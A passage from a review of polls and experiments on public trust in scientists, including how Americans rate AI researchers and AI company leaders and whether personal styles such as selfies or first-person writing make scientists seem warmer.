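The two kinds of research seem to disagree mainly because "cold" is a comparison between groups, while "trusted" describes a position on a scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rate nurses 4.5 out of 5 for warmth, scientists 3.6 and politicians 2.2. Scientists are above the midpoint, so the average person thinks they mean well. But the same ratings would put scientists in a colder cluster if a psychologist sorted them alongside nurses and teachers, and in a warmer one if the comparison were with politicians.

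In the 68-country survey, scientists score lower for benevolence and integrity than for competence, which is one kind of warmth deficit. The survey can't show whether they also score lower for warmth than comparable groups. Pew's list allows comparisons between groups, but it covers powerful people and institutions and doesn't include nurses. School principals are the closest it has to a caring profession, and scientists did better than principals.

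Whether an audience starts out suspicious of a scientist depends on where it rates scientists on the scale. If another speaker contradicts the scientist, how much the audience trusts each of them also matters. That speaker is more likely to be a politician or a company spokesman than a nurse, and Americans trust the motives of politicians and business leaders much less than those of scientists.

Another difference is that Fiske and Dupree asked about scientists' reputation, while Pew and Cologna et al. asked people for their own views. This could explain part of the disagreement, but none of these studies asked the same people both questions.

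### Trust depends on which scientist

In May 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,262 British adults for King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports that 63% had high trust in scientists in general, meaning a score of at least seven out of ten. Only 5% gave a score of three or lower. The other figures are from Research Agenda's *Data* (2026).

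The figure was 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for scientists in private companies. Climate scientists have a trust gap of nine points, which is evidence against the suggestion from Fiske and Dupree's small poll that people distrust climate scientists less than others. The British figures are better evidence because they come from one large sample. The average also doesn't show a political split, which King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) describes as the widest for any field of research.

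The gap for company scientists is more than three times as large. Perhaps people assume that an employer with something to sell decides what its scientists may say. In the sample, 46% agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders dislike, and only 16% disagreed. Responding to one of the survey's harsher statements, 29% agreed that scientists will sacrifice other people's well-being to advance their research, and 27% disagreed.

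These answers are hard to reconcile with 63% reporting high trust. All the statements about honesty and transparency were unflattering, and people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, so the true level of suspicion may be lower. But some people probably do hold both views, just as a patient can trust a doctor's diagnosis while suspecting that a drug company paid for the doctor's last conference.

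Duffy and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether scientists seem expert than on whether people feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". More in Common's *Institutional trust Science*, another British study, also links trust to the belief that scientists share one's values and don't talk down to people. The idea is close to the definition of warmth, and it fits the finding by Gligorić and colleagues that morality predicts trust better than competence does. The evidence is only correlational, so people may instead conclude that scientists are on their side because they already trust them.

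### Scientists who appear in the media

Most people know scientists only from the media. Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025), in *They never appear on TV*, added questions about "visible scientists", those who regularly appear in the media, to the German and South African parts of the 68-country survey and analysed 1,000 responses from each country. Asked to name up to three living visible scientists from their own country, most respondents left the answer blank. General questions about trust in scientists therefore mostly measure a stereotype rather than experience of particular scientists.

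Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how far certain descriptions fit visible scientists and how far they *should* fit.

| Description | Germany: are | Germany: should be | South Africa: are | South Africa: should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-spoken and easy to follow | 3.52 | 4.14 | 4.05 | 4.38 |
| Of good scientific reputation | 3.49 | 4.01 | 4.05 | 4.56 |
| Likeable and inspiring | 3.10 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 4.05 |
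| Criticised for seeking the limelight | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Open about their private lives | 2.13 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.11 |

The question about the limelight is the only one in this list about motives. Germans averaged exactly the midpoint and South Africans slightly below it, so neither public was convinced that visible scientists have a reputation for vanity. Even that is uncertain because of the question's wording, since someone could agree that critics accuse television scientists of seeking attention but think the critics are unfair.

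People in both countries wanted visible scientists to be more likeable than they seemed, but cared more about clear speech and a good reputation. They had little interest in hearing about scientists' private lives, so a scientist who talks about their children on television to seem warmer may be offering these audiences something they didn't want.

### Is there a crisis of trust?

Seyd's review of the survey evidence, *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?* (2025), finds little sign of a general crisis. In Britain, the share of people who trust scientists to tell the truth has grown since 1997. A 2024 poll in 32 countries found that 56% of people trusted scientists and 15% distrusted them. In the United States, about 40% have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, a similar share have some, and about 10% have hardly any.

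Seyd argues that many people worry about trust because they see others refusing vaccines or dismissing climate science and assume that distrust is the cause. But people's behaviour also depends on fear, their wider beliefs, and what political parties and the media tell them. Someone who is terrified of needles may skip a vaccination despite believing what immunologists say. On this view, the problem is that scientific messages have limited influence, and raising trust further might not change much. Seyd adds that more trust isn't always better, because people who trust too easily will also believe claims that are wrong.

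Seyd's argument shows that ignored advice is poor evidence of distrust, but not that distrust has no effect. A small distrustful minority can matter a good deal when a policy needs wide cooperation. Seyd also accepts that people are more critical of scientists' impartiality, benevolence and transparency than overall trust scores suggest, and recommends paying attention to scientists' place in society rather than only stressing their competence.

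Newer figures weaken the claim that trust is holding steady. The British charitable foundation Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for its Global Monitor. CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds* reports that 72% had some or a lot of trust in science, down from 80% in 2020. The share who trusted scientists "a lot" fell from 43% to 32%.

Measuring from 2020 makes the decline in trust in science look steeper, because trust rose early in the pandemic. From 77% in 2018, trust fell five points. Tim Weninger, a computer scientist who contributed to the 68-country survey, told CIDRAP that "erosion" describes the change better than "crisis". That seems right for the world as a whole, but the 11-point drop in strong trust in scientists is larger than Seyd's review would lead readers to expect.

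In Britain, the change looks more like doubt than hostility. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science* reports more neutral and uncertain answers since the pandemic, especially among young people. According to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026), the uncertainty is about researchers' integrity and intentions.

### The American divide

The United States is the clearest exception to Seyd's picture, as Seyd acknowledges. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The Republican figure fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely recovered. Before 2000, Republicans generally trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

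Education doesn't close the partisan gap in confidence in scientists. Among Democrats, 56% of graduates and 37% of non-graduates have a great deal of confidence. Among Republicans, the figures are 15% and 13%. If distrust came mainly from not knowing much about science, Republican graduates should be noticeably more confident than other Republicans.

Average trust in science can be high even when the public is deeply divided. Salisbury notes in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* that 52% of Americans told Wellcome's interviewers that they trust science "a lot", twice the average for all countries. Even among Republicans, those with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists outnumber the rest by nearly two to one.

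Elsewhere, politics usually matters less. Cologna and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale and a liberal-conservative scale. They found no credible link between trust and left-right position in 41 countries, or between trust and liberal-conservative position in 48. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Cologna and colleagues suggest that party leaders may matter more than ideology, because leaders on either side can teach their supporters to distrust scientists.

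Views of scientists in Britain may be starting to divide along party lines, as they have in the United States. In the King's College London survey, 71% of Green supporters, 60% of Labour supporters and 50% of Conservatives felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’*. Half of Reform supporters also said that scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, compared with 27% of the public. A speaker who relies on the national average could badly misjudge how Reform supporters, or supporters of other parties, see scientists.

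### What a single question leaves out

Most long-running polls measure trust with one question, and small differences in wording can change the result. In 2025, 52% of Americans said they trusted science "a lot", but only 28% said they had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The first question is about science as a whole, while the second is about scientists' motives.

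A single score also can't show why a person doubts scientists. One person may think scientists are honest but often wrong, while another thinks they are clever but controlled by outside interests. Both might answer "not too much", but the first needs better evidence and the second needs a reason to trust the speaker's motives. The 68-country survey and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's measure in the United States avoid this problem by using separate questions for each quality.

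Seyd also criticizes these polls for measuring low trust but not distrust. A warning might persuade someone who has no particular reason to rely on scientists, but someone who believes that scientists lie might take it as a sign that the danger is invented. Polls that offer only degrees of trust put both people near the bottom of the scale.

General trust in scientists may also be a poor guide to what people do when following advice requires sacrifice. Cologna and colleagues tried to address this by asking how willing people were to rely on scientists' guidance, and those who trusted scientists more were more willing. But stating willingness in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, and the survey did not check whether anyone took the advice.

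## Surveys about AI scientists and technology leaders

Many of the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe come from AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. The occupation ratings leave out AI researchers, and most surveys of trust in science don't ask about them separately. But since 2024, several pollsters have asked Americans about both groups. Respondents consider AI scientists fairly competent but trust them much less than other scientists. They seem to judge technology executives even more harshly, although those questions mix motives with other things.

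### Thirteen statements about scientists

The most detailed ratings of AI scientists come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It asks a nationally representative panel of American adults how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with 13 statements about scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists’ credibility slips* (2024) describes the five factors that the statements form:

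- Credibility covers whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence covers whether they act superior, cut corners, or create unintended consequences that replace old problems with new ones.
- Unbiasedness covers whether their conclusions are impartial and whether they can overcome human and political biases.
- Self-correction covers whether peer review catches their mistakes, and whether they take responsibility for errors and act to prevent fraud.
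- Benefit covers whether their findings help the country and people like the respondent.

None of the five factors is a warmth scale. Credibility is the closest, but it includes competence, so a single credibility score can hide a difference between the two. The individual statements are therefore more useful than the factors. "Trustworthy" is close to morality, and "share my values" resembles the idea that scientists are on one's side, which Duffy and colleagues found important in Britain. None of the statements covers whether scientists are friendly.

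*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's ratings of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The panel rated climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people) and the other two groups in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). In the table, higher scores are always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think scientists create them.

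| Factor | Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility | Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Don't act superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Prudence | Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
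| Prudence | Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiasedness | Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Unbiasedness | Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Self-correction | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Self-correction | Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Benefit | Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
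| Benefit | Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored below scientists in general on all 13 statements, and below climate scientists on 11. Their overall rating did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans started using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that people aren't merely wary of AI because it is new, but one year is a short time in which to test that.

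### What people hold against AI scientists

Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall rating to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists did receive their lowest score on this point in both years. In early 2024, 59% of respondents agreed that AI scientists create unintended consequences, and 9% disagreed.

But scientists in general also score badly on unintended consequences, so beliefs about those consequences account for less of the difference between the groups than this explanation suggests. In 2025, AI scientists scored lower than scientists in general by 0.52 points on unintended consequences, 0.59 on trustworthiness, 0.54 on benefit to people like the respondent and 0.52 on shared values. The average gap across the statements in each factor was 0.52 for benefit and 0.46 for credibility, but only 0.23 for prudence, because AI scientists did nearly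 as well as scientists in general on superiority and cutting corners.

Respondents thought AI scientists and climate scientists were about equally beneficial to people like themselves, but rated AI scientists 0.65 points lower for trustworthiness and 0.64 lower for shared values. Doubts about usefulness therefore probably don't explain those gaps. AI scientists do much worse on the two statements closest to warmth whichever group they are compared with.

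AI scientists therefore have a warmth deficit in both senses, with a trustworthiness score well below that of other scientists and 0.68 points below their own competence score. For scientists in general, trustworthiness is 0.35 points below competence. The 2024 percentages show the same pattern: 49% agreed that AI scientists are competent and 28% that they are trustworthy, compared with 70% and 59% for scientists in general.

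Much of this looks like doubt rather than hostility. The trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. Only 15% agreed that AI scientists share their values and 35% disagreed, so about half did neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked how much respondents trust scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, which is close to benevolence. Just 12% trusted AI scientists a great deal or a lot to do this, compared with 36% for scientists and 39% for climate scientists. These figures exclude respondents who reported a moderate amount of trust.

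People also don't seem to suspect AI scientists of unusual amounts of research misconduct. AI scientists scored only 0.06 points below scientists in general on preventing fraud and 0.11 below on taking responsibility for mistakes. People's doubts seem to be more about whom the work serves and what it will lead to.

The belief that AI scientists' work has unintended consequences may not weaken their warnings. It reflects doubt about their foresight more than about their warmth. It is also a mild version of the claim in an AI catastrophe warning, so someone who holds it might readily believe an AI scientist who says that the next problem could be enormous. This is a guess, because the panel didn't rate any warnings.

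It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind. In 2024, half the panel answered questions about "scientists studying AI", a phrase that covers a university professor, an engineer at OpenAI and arguably a sociologist who interviews chatbot users. In the King's College London survey, British adults trusted company scientists far less than scientists in general. If Americans do too, and assume that AI scientists work for companies, part of the deficit comes from distrust of company scientists in general.

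### A weak link with politics

Liberals rated all three groups of scientists higher than conservatives did, but the difference was smallest for AI scientists. On the five-point scale, the difference was 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023 and 0.85 for scientists in general in 2025. For AI scientists, it fell from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and only 2% of that for AI scientists in the latest survey.

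Media habits and ideology together accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 7% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists in 2025. Perhaps party leaders and partisan broadcasters hadn't yet told their audiences what to think of AI scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter says that AI has not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

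Walter and colleagues also tested which views of scientists predict support for federal research funding. For climate science, credibility was the strongest predictor (a standardised coefficient of 0.33). For AI in 2025, perceived benefit was the strongest (0.31), and the coefficient for credibility was about half as large (0.16). When deciding whether to support funding for AI research, people seem to care more about its benefits to them than about who does it. This may not hold for warnings, because listeners have to rely on the speaker's word about something that hasn't happened.

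Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found similar agreement between Democrats and Republicans about the technology itself. They surveyed 2,519 American adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. Nearly 70% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, though 52% also expected valuable ones.

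The parties did differ in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, which is a question of benevolence. This suggests that politics could affect how people respond to AI warnings even when the parties see the danger alike, because two equally worried voters could still disagree about whether a scientist who talks about AI is looking out for them.

### Nine technology leaders

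In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the research company Generation Lab published a poll that named nine technology leaders and asked young Americans "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The sample was 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 (TechRadar, *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*). The "trust" figures below come from TechSpot, and the "don't trust" figures from TechRadar and Wilkins.

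| Leader | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | – | About 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

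News reports give different figures for distrust of Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts it at about 75%, while TechRadar rounds it to about 70%. Wilkins reports 69%, which is probably right because it and the 31% in TechSpot's account add up to 100%.

With a sample of this size, each percentage could be off by about three points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The low scores for Thiel and Karp are clearer. TechSpot links those scores to Palantir's work for immigration authorities and the Pentagon, which is a reason to object to the company whether or not one thinks its leaders are honest.

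Altman, Musk and Amodei, who have all warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, came second, third and seventh in the ranking. The ranking can't isolate the effect of these warnings, but it provides no evidence that they have led young people to see these leaders as responsible.

#### Distrusted, or unknown?

For each leader, the "trust" and "don't trust" percentages add up to about 100, so either respondents couldn't answer "don't know" or the published figures leave those answers out. This matters a lot for less famous leaders, because someone who has never heard of Dario Amodei has no reason to choose "trust" and would naturally choose "don't trust".

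Another polling company, Morning Consult, does let people say they have no opinion. In March and April 2026, it asked American adults whether they trusted each of several AI brands to do the right thing, and *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results. For Anthropic, 17% had some or a lot of trust, 9% had little or none, and 73% had no opinion. For OpenAI, the figures were 32%, 23% and 44%.

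Most people with an opinion trusted both companies. The two polls needn't agree exactly, because trusting a company is different from trusting the person who runs it, and Gen Z was the least trusting age group in the Morning Consult data. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the 75% distrust of Amodei comes from people who don't know who he is.

A question with only two possible answers therefore groups people who don't know a leader with people who suspect that leader of lying. Seyd criticizes polls about scientists for the same confusion of low trust with distrust.

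### What "responsibly" measures

The CNBC poll is not a very good measure of how much young people dislike or disbelieve these leaders, although headlines treat it as one. To trust someone to act responsibly on AI, a person has to think that the leader means well, has good judgement and is free to act on it. A respondent may believe that a chief executive sincerely wants to be careful, but expect investors and rival companies to make that impossible. That respondent would honestly answer "don't trust" despite seeing the leader as warm.

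Trust scores are also lower when the question is about AI. In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whom they trust to use AI responsibly. Laughlin reports net trust, the share who trust a group minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, but banks (−7), schools and universities (−3), and healthcare providers and hospitals (−1) also had negative scores. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

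People don't usually regard hospitals as cold, so if even hospitals fall below zero, the question must be measuring unease about AI as well as opinions of whoever is using it. That same spring, leading AI brands had an average net trust of +8.5 when Morning Consult asked a general question about doing the right thing. Morning Consult's polls can therefore show that people trust or distrust AI companies on balance, depending on what it asks people to trust them with.

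Young people's answers about the nine leaders also seem less unusual when compared with their opinion of business as a whole. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In the CNBC poll, eight of the nine leaders scored at least 20%, although the two polls used different age ranges and answer options.

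The question also doesn't show whether people would believe a warning. Trusting a chief executive to act responsibly means being comfortable leaving decisions to them, which is different from accepting their claims about the world. Believing a warning can even reduce trust. If Altman says that AI could kill everyone, a listener who is convinced has a strong reason not to trust a company that keeps building it, and would count as distrustful in the poll because the warning worked. Another listener might trust Altman completely and therefore conclude that he will surely prevent any disaster.

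### Disliking a person and distrusting a motive

Some polls instead ask whether people have a favourable opinion of an executive. Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters this question in December 2025. The results are in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion |
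|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 34% | 49% | 18% |

More voters both liked and disliked Zuckerberg than Altman, because far more had an opinion of him. Of the voters with an opinion of Altman, 47% viewed him favourably, compared with 40% for Zuckerberg. Those shares are clearly above the 31% and 29% who trusted them in the CNBC poll, so some people may like an executive without trusting that person with AI. The comparison is loose, because the CNBC poll covered young adults and this one covered voters of all ages. The voters had also just answered seven questions about AI's effects, five of which described harms, which may have made their opinions less favourable.

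Favourability covers a person's manner, wealth, politics and products, and only partly their motives. A voter might find Zuckerberg awkward and resent the hours their children spend on Instagram, yet see no reason to think he is lying about AI. Another might enjoy Musk's jokes but assume that everything he says about AI is meant to hurt a competitor. The second voter's suspicion would affect how they receive a warning about AI, yet they might well tell a pollster that they like Musk. A single question about liking can't capture the earlier distinction between sociability and morality.

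Morning Consult came closer to asking about motives in its May 2026 survey. Respondents saw statements about American AI companies, and Laughlin reports the share who agreed with each.

| Statement about AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|
| Dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| Put profit before the public good | 31% |
| Are run by people who are not trustworthy | 28% |
| Are innovative, with impressive technology | 24% |
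| Are sincerely interested in limiting harm | 13% |
| Are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Have leaders who are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |

More than twice as many respondents agreed that the leaders are untrustworthy as agreed that they are trustworthy, but most agreed with neither statement. This is consistent with the large number who had no opinion of particular brands. Fewer than a quarter agreed that the companies are innovative, so the answers don't show the admiration for ability that the stereotype content model predicts for an envied group. However, people who dislike the companies may have been reluctant to call them innovative because it is a compliment.

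A third of Americans expect AI companies to play down risks, which is the accusation at the top of the table. An executive who warns of catastrophe does the opposite. Some listeners may find the warning more believable for that reason, as people often do when someone admits a fault in their own product. Others may think the executive wants publicity or favourable laws. The ratings can't show which reaction is more common.

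### The reputations of AI companies

AI companies do better in reputation rankings than their leaders do in polls. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in that year's Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the companies most visible to Americans. Anthropic's high rank is surprising given Amodei's 24% in the CNBC poll.

The method explains some of the difference. The Harris Poll (2026) compiled its list of 100 companies by asking 6,226 people which companies had the best and worst reputations. Another 18,523 people then rated up to two companies each on six dimensions of reputation, with about 325 raters per company. They rated only companies they said they were somewhat or very familiar with, so most of the people who had no opinion of Anthropic in the Morning Consult data would not have rated it here.

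Each rank comes from a score that combines all six dimensions. A company can gain places for its products even if raters doubt its ethics, so Anthropic's rank doesn't show that people find it especially honest. Axios mentions that the company refused to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which angered the Trump administration. Refusing a powerful customer, at a risk to its own business, might persuade people that a company is moral, but the poll didn't test whether it had.

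These company ratings increasingly differ by political party. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was one point. Morning Consult found a similar trend for AI brands as a group. Democrats' net trust fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

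This is the opposite of the pattern in the Annenberg surveys, where liberals rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did. The surveys come from different years and measure politics differently, but the contrast makes sense if Democrats see AI scientists as part of science and OpenAI as big business. Some Democrats could then dismiss a warning from a chief executive that they would accept from a professor, and some Republicans could do the reverse.

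### Researchers and executives in the same question

Comparing separate polls is risky, so the most useful surveys ask the same people about both researchers and companies. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI surveyed 2,000 Americans. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 50% trusted university researchers to build AI, more than any other group, and 49% trusted the American military.

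A newer survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked which sources people would trust most for guidance on AI safety, a topic closer to the subject of a warning. The company polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Respondents most often chose AI researchers at universities or non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. The institute reports that 69% would most trust the AI researchers or international bodies on the list.

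That survey grouped "AI company executives and engineers" into a single option, which wasn't among the leading choices. He and colleagues found that people see engineers as far warmer than chief executives, so an engineer who leaves an AI company and warns about its products might start with much more goodwill than the company's head. We can't test this with the survey because it combined the two groups.

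Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and company staff equally. People with high scores preferred university researchers, but 26% of them trusted no one. Learning more about AI may lead people to distinguish between these groups, although education or age could also explain the pattern.

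Anthropic paid for a much larger survey, which YouGov carried out among 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. In it, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). As an AI company, Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate this figure.

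The federal government scored 20% in the YouGov survey, above AI companies. But when Morning Consult asked about *using* AI responsibly, the government's net trust was −28, compared with −14 for AI companies. Americans may think companies handle the technology more competently than officials do, but still not want companies to set the rules. That would fit a stereotype of AI companies as able but self-interested.

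In both surveys, independence seems to help. University researchers and independent experts have less to gain from selling AI than a chief executive does, so the stereotype content model would predict that people see them as warmer. But the options also differed in expertise, and neither survey asked why people chose as they did. Respondents may prefer a professor because they expect a professor to have no shares in the company, or because they expect a professor to know more.

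About one in five adults in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%), and conservatives (29%).

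## Experiments on making scientists seem warmer

Researchers use experiments to test whether scientists can change how people see them, which surveys can't show. They randomly give people different versions of a post, article or video and ask them to rate the scientist behind it. Several techniques make an individual scientist seem warmer, usually by a small amount and without a clear loss of perceived competence. There is less evidence that these techniques make scientists seem more honest, and very little that they work on people who were already suspicious.

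The scientists in these experiments study subjects such as ants, ancient corn or the climate, so the results apply to AI researchers only by analogy. The experiments also use different rating scales, which makes the gains hard to compare. Researchers often address this by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

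### Smiling selfies

In *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* (2019), Jarreau, Cancellare and colleagues tested whether scientists seem warmer when they appear in their own photographs. They showed 1,620 Americans seven Instagram posts each. Some saw only objects and equipment from a laboratory or field site, while others saw the same scenes with the scientist smiling at the camera. The posts came from either seven men or seven women. A control group saw an account called "Humans of Broadway".

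| Rating | Objects only, men | Objects only, women | Selfies, men | Selfies, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of these scientists (1–5) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Competence of these scientists (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.64 |
| Trustworthiness of these scientists (1–7) | 5.16 | 5.31 | 5.47 | 5.63 |
| Warmth of scientists in general (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.52 |
| Competence of scientists in general (1–5) | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4.07 | 4.09 |

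The selfies made the scientists seem 0.6 points warmer on average, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Perceived trustworthiness rose by 0.3 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and perceived competence barely changed. The study found no sign of the compensation effect, perhaps because each participant saw only one kind of post and had nothing to compare it with.

The gain in warmth is so large partly because people who saw only equipment had to guess how warm the unseen photographer was, and their answers averaged close to the midpoint of 3. The experiment therefore shows that a smiling face seems warmer than no face at all. Jarreau and colleagues didn't include an unsmiling portrait, which would have shown how much the smile contributed.

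The women in the selfies seemed warmer than the men, but this difference disappeared when Jarreau and colleagues controlled for perceived attractiveness. With that control, selfies still raised warmth by about half a point, but women in selfies scored lower for competence than men who had posted only equipment (3.48 against 3.65). Attractiveness may therefore have hidden a small loss of perceived competence, although the losses were not statistically significant when selfies were compared with equipment posts by scientists of the same sex.

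Seeing seven friendly scientists only slightly improved people's views of scientists in general. The women's selfies raised warmth ratings of scientists in general by about 0.2 points, and the men's by 0.1, which could be chance. That rating averaged scores on nine words, including "sociable", "friendly", "honest" and "ethical", so the gain could reflect perceived sociability, morality or both.

### Scientists telling their own story

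Scientists usually report their work in an impersonal style. Saffran and colleagues tested whether a more personal style makes them seem more authentic. They recruited 500 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 432 who passed an attention check. Everyone read a short report on how plants became crops, which used the dating of ancient corn cobs as an example. The control version followed academic convention. The other four used the first person, and three of these also included something about the researcher.

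Participants rated the researcher on two scales from 1 to 5. "Connection" covered respect for the audience, passion for the work and self-understanding. "Integrity" covered whether personal gain, funders or colleagues might sway the researcher. The table shows the difference between each version and the control, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

| Version | Connection | Integrity |
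|---|---|---|
| First person only | +0.26* | +0.31 |
| First person, and future discoveries may change the findings | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| First person, and how the researcher became interested | +0.29* | +0.36* |
| First person, and an earlier mistake by the researcher | +0.11 | +0.32 |

The significant gains are around 0.4 standard deviations. Saffran and colleagues conclude that the best approach is to explain in the first person how one's interest began, but that version did not score significantly higher than plain first person. Three of the four versions raised integrity by nearly the same amount, and with fewer than 100 people per version, which of these gains reached significance is mostly luck. The fourth version, about future discoveries, did not raise integrity.

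Saffran and colleagues deliberately left expertise out of their definition of authenticity, so the study can't show whether the personal style made the researcher seem less competent. One of the six connection questions did ask how knowledgeable the researcher was, so that scale slightly mixes perceived knowledge with connection.

An experiment with video had a less encouraging result. Ruzi, Lee and Smith (2021), in *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, showed 515 people a video of about two and a half minutes on the discovery of a new ant species. In one version, a scientist presented the work as their own, and in another, the same presenter described other people's research. The two scripts differed in only 14 places, where the first used "I" or "my" instead of "scientists" or "researchers". The presenter also had the title "Dr" in the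 first version. A third version had text on the screen and no presenter.

On scales from 1 to 7, the scientist scored 6.04 for expertise and the outside presenter 5.67, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. For trustworthiness, which included "honest" and "unselfish", the scores were 5.81 and 5.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Speaking as the scientist therefore clearly raised only perceived expertise, and people already see scientists as experts. The title may account for some of the increase.

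Ruzi and colleagues also found no significant change in how warm people thought scientists in general were. They suggest that one scientist in one video isn't enough to shift a stereotype, whereas viewers of the selfies saw seven scientists. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. People who saw either presenter rated scientists in general 3.64 for warmth, compared with 3.52 among people who saw no presenter. The 0.12 difference is close to the average gain from the selfies, but Ruzi and colleagues' study was too small to detect it reliably.

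#### Humour

An experiment by Davis and colleagues, which Ruzi and colleagues summarise, suggests that humour can reduce belief. Viewers watched a video on climate change narrated either by a self-described scientist telling a humorous personal story or by an unidentified narrator using the formal tone of a documentary. They liked and believed the formal version more.

Viewers without a college education liked the humorous version more than other viewers did, and it helped people answer three of four memory questions. The narrations differed in formality and the narrator's identity as well as humour, so the jokes may not have caused the loss of belief.

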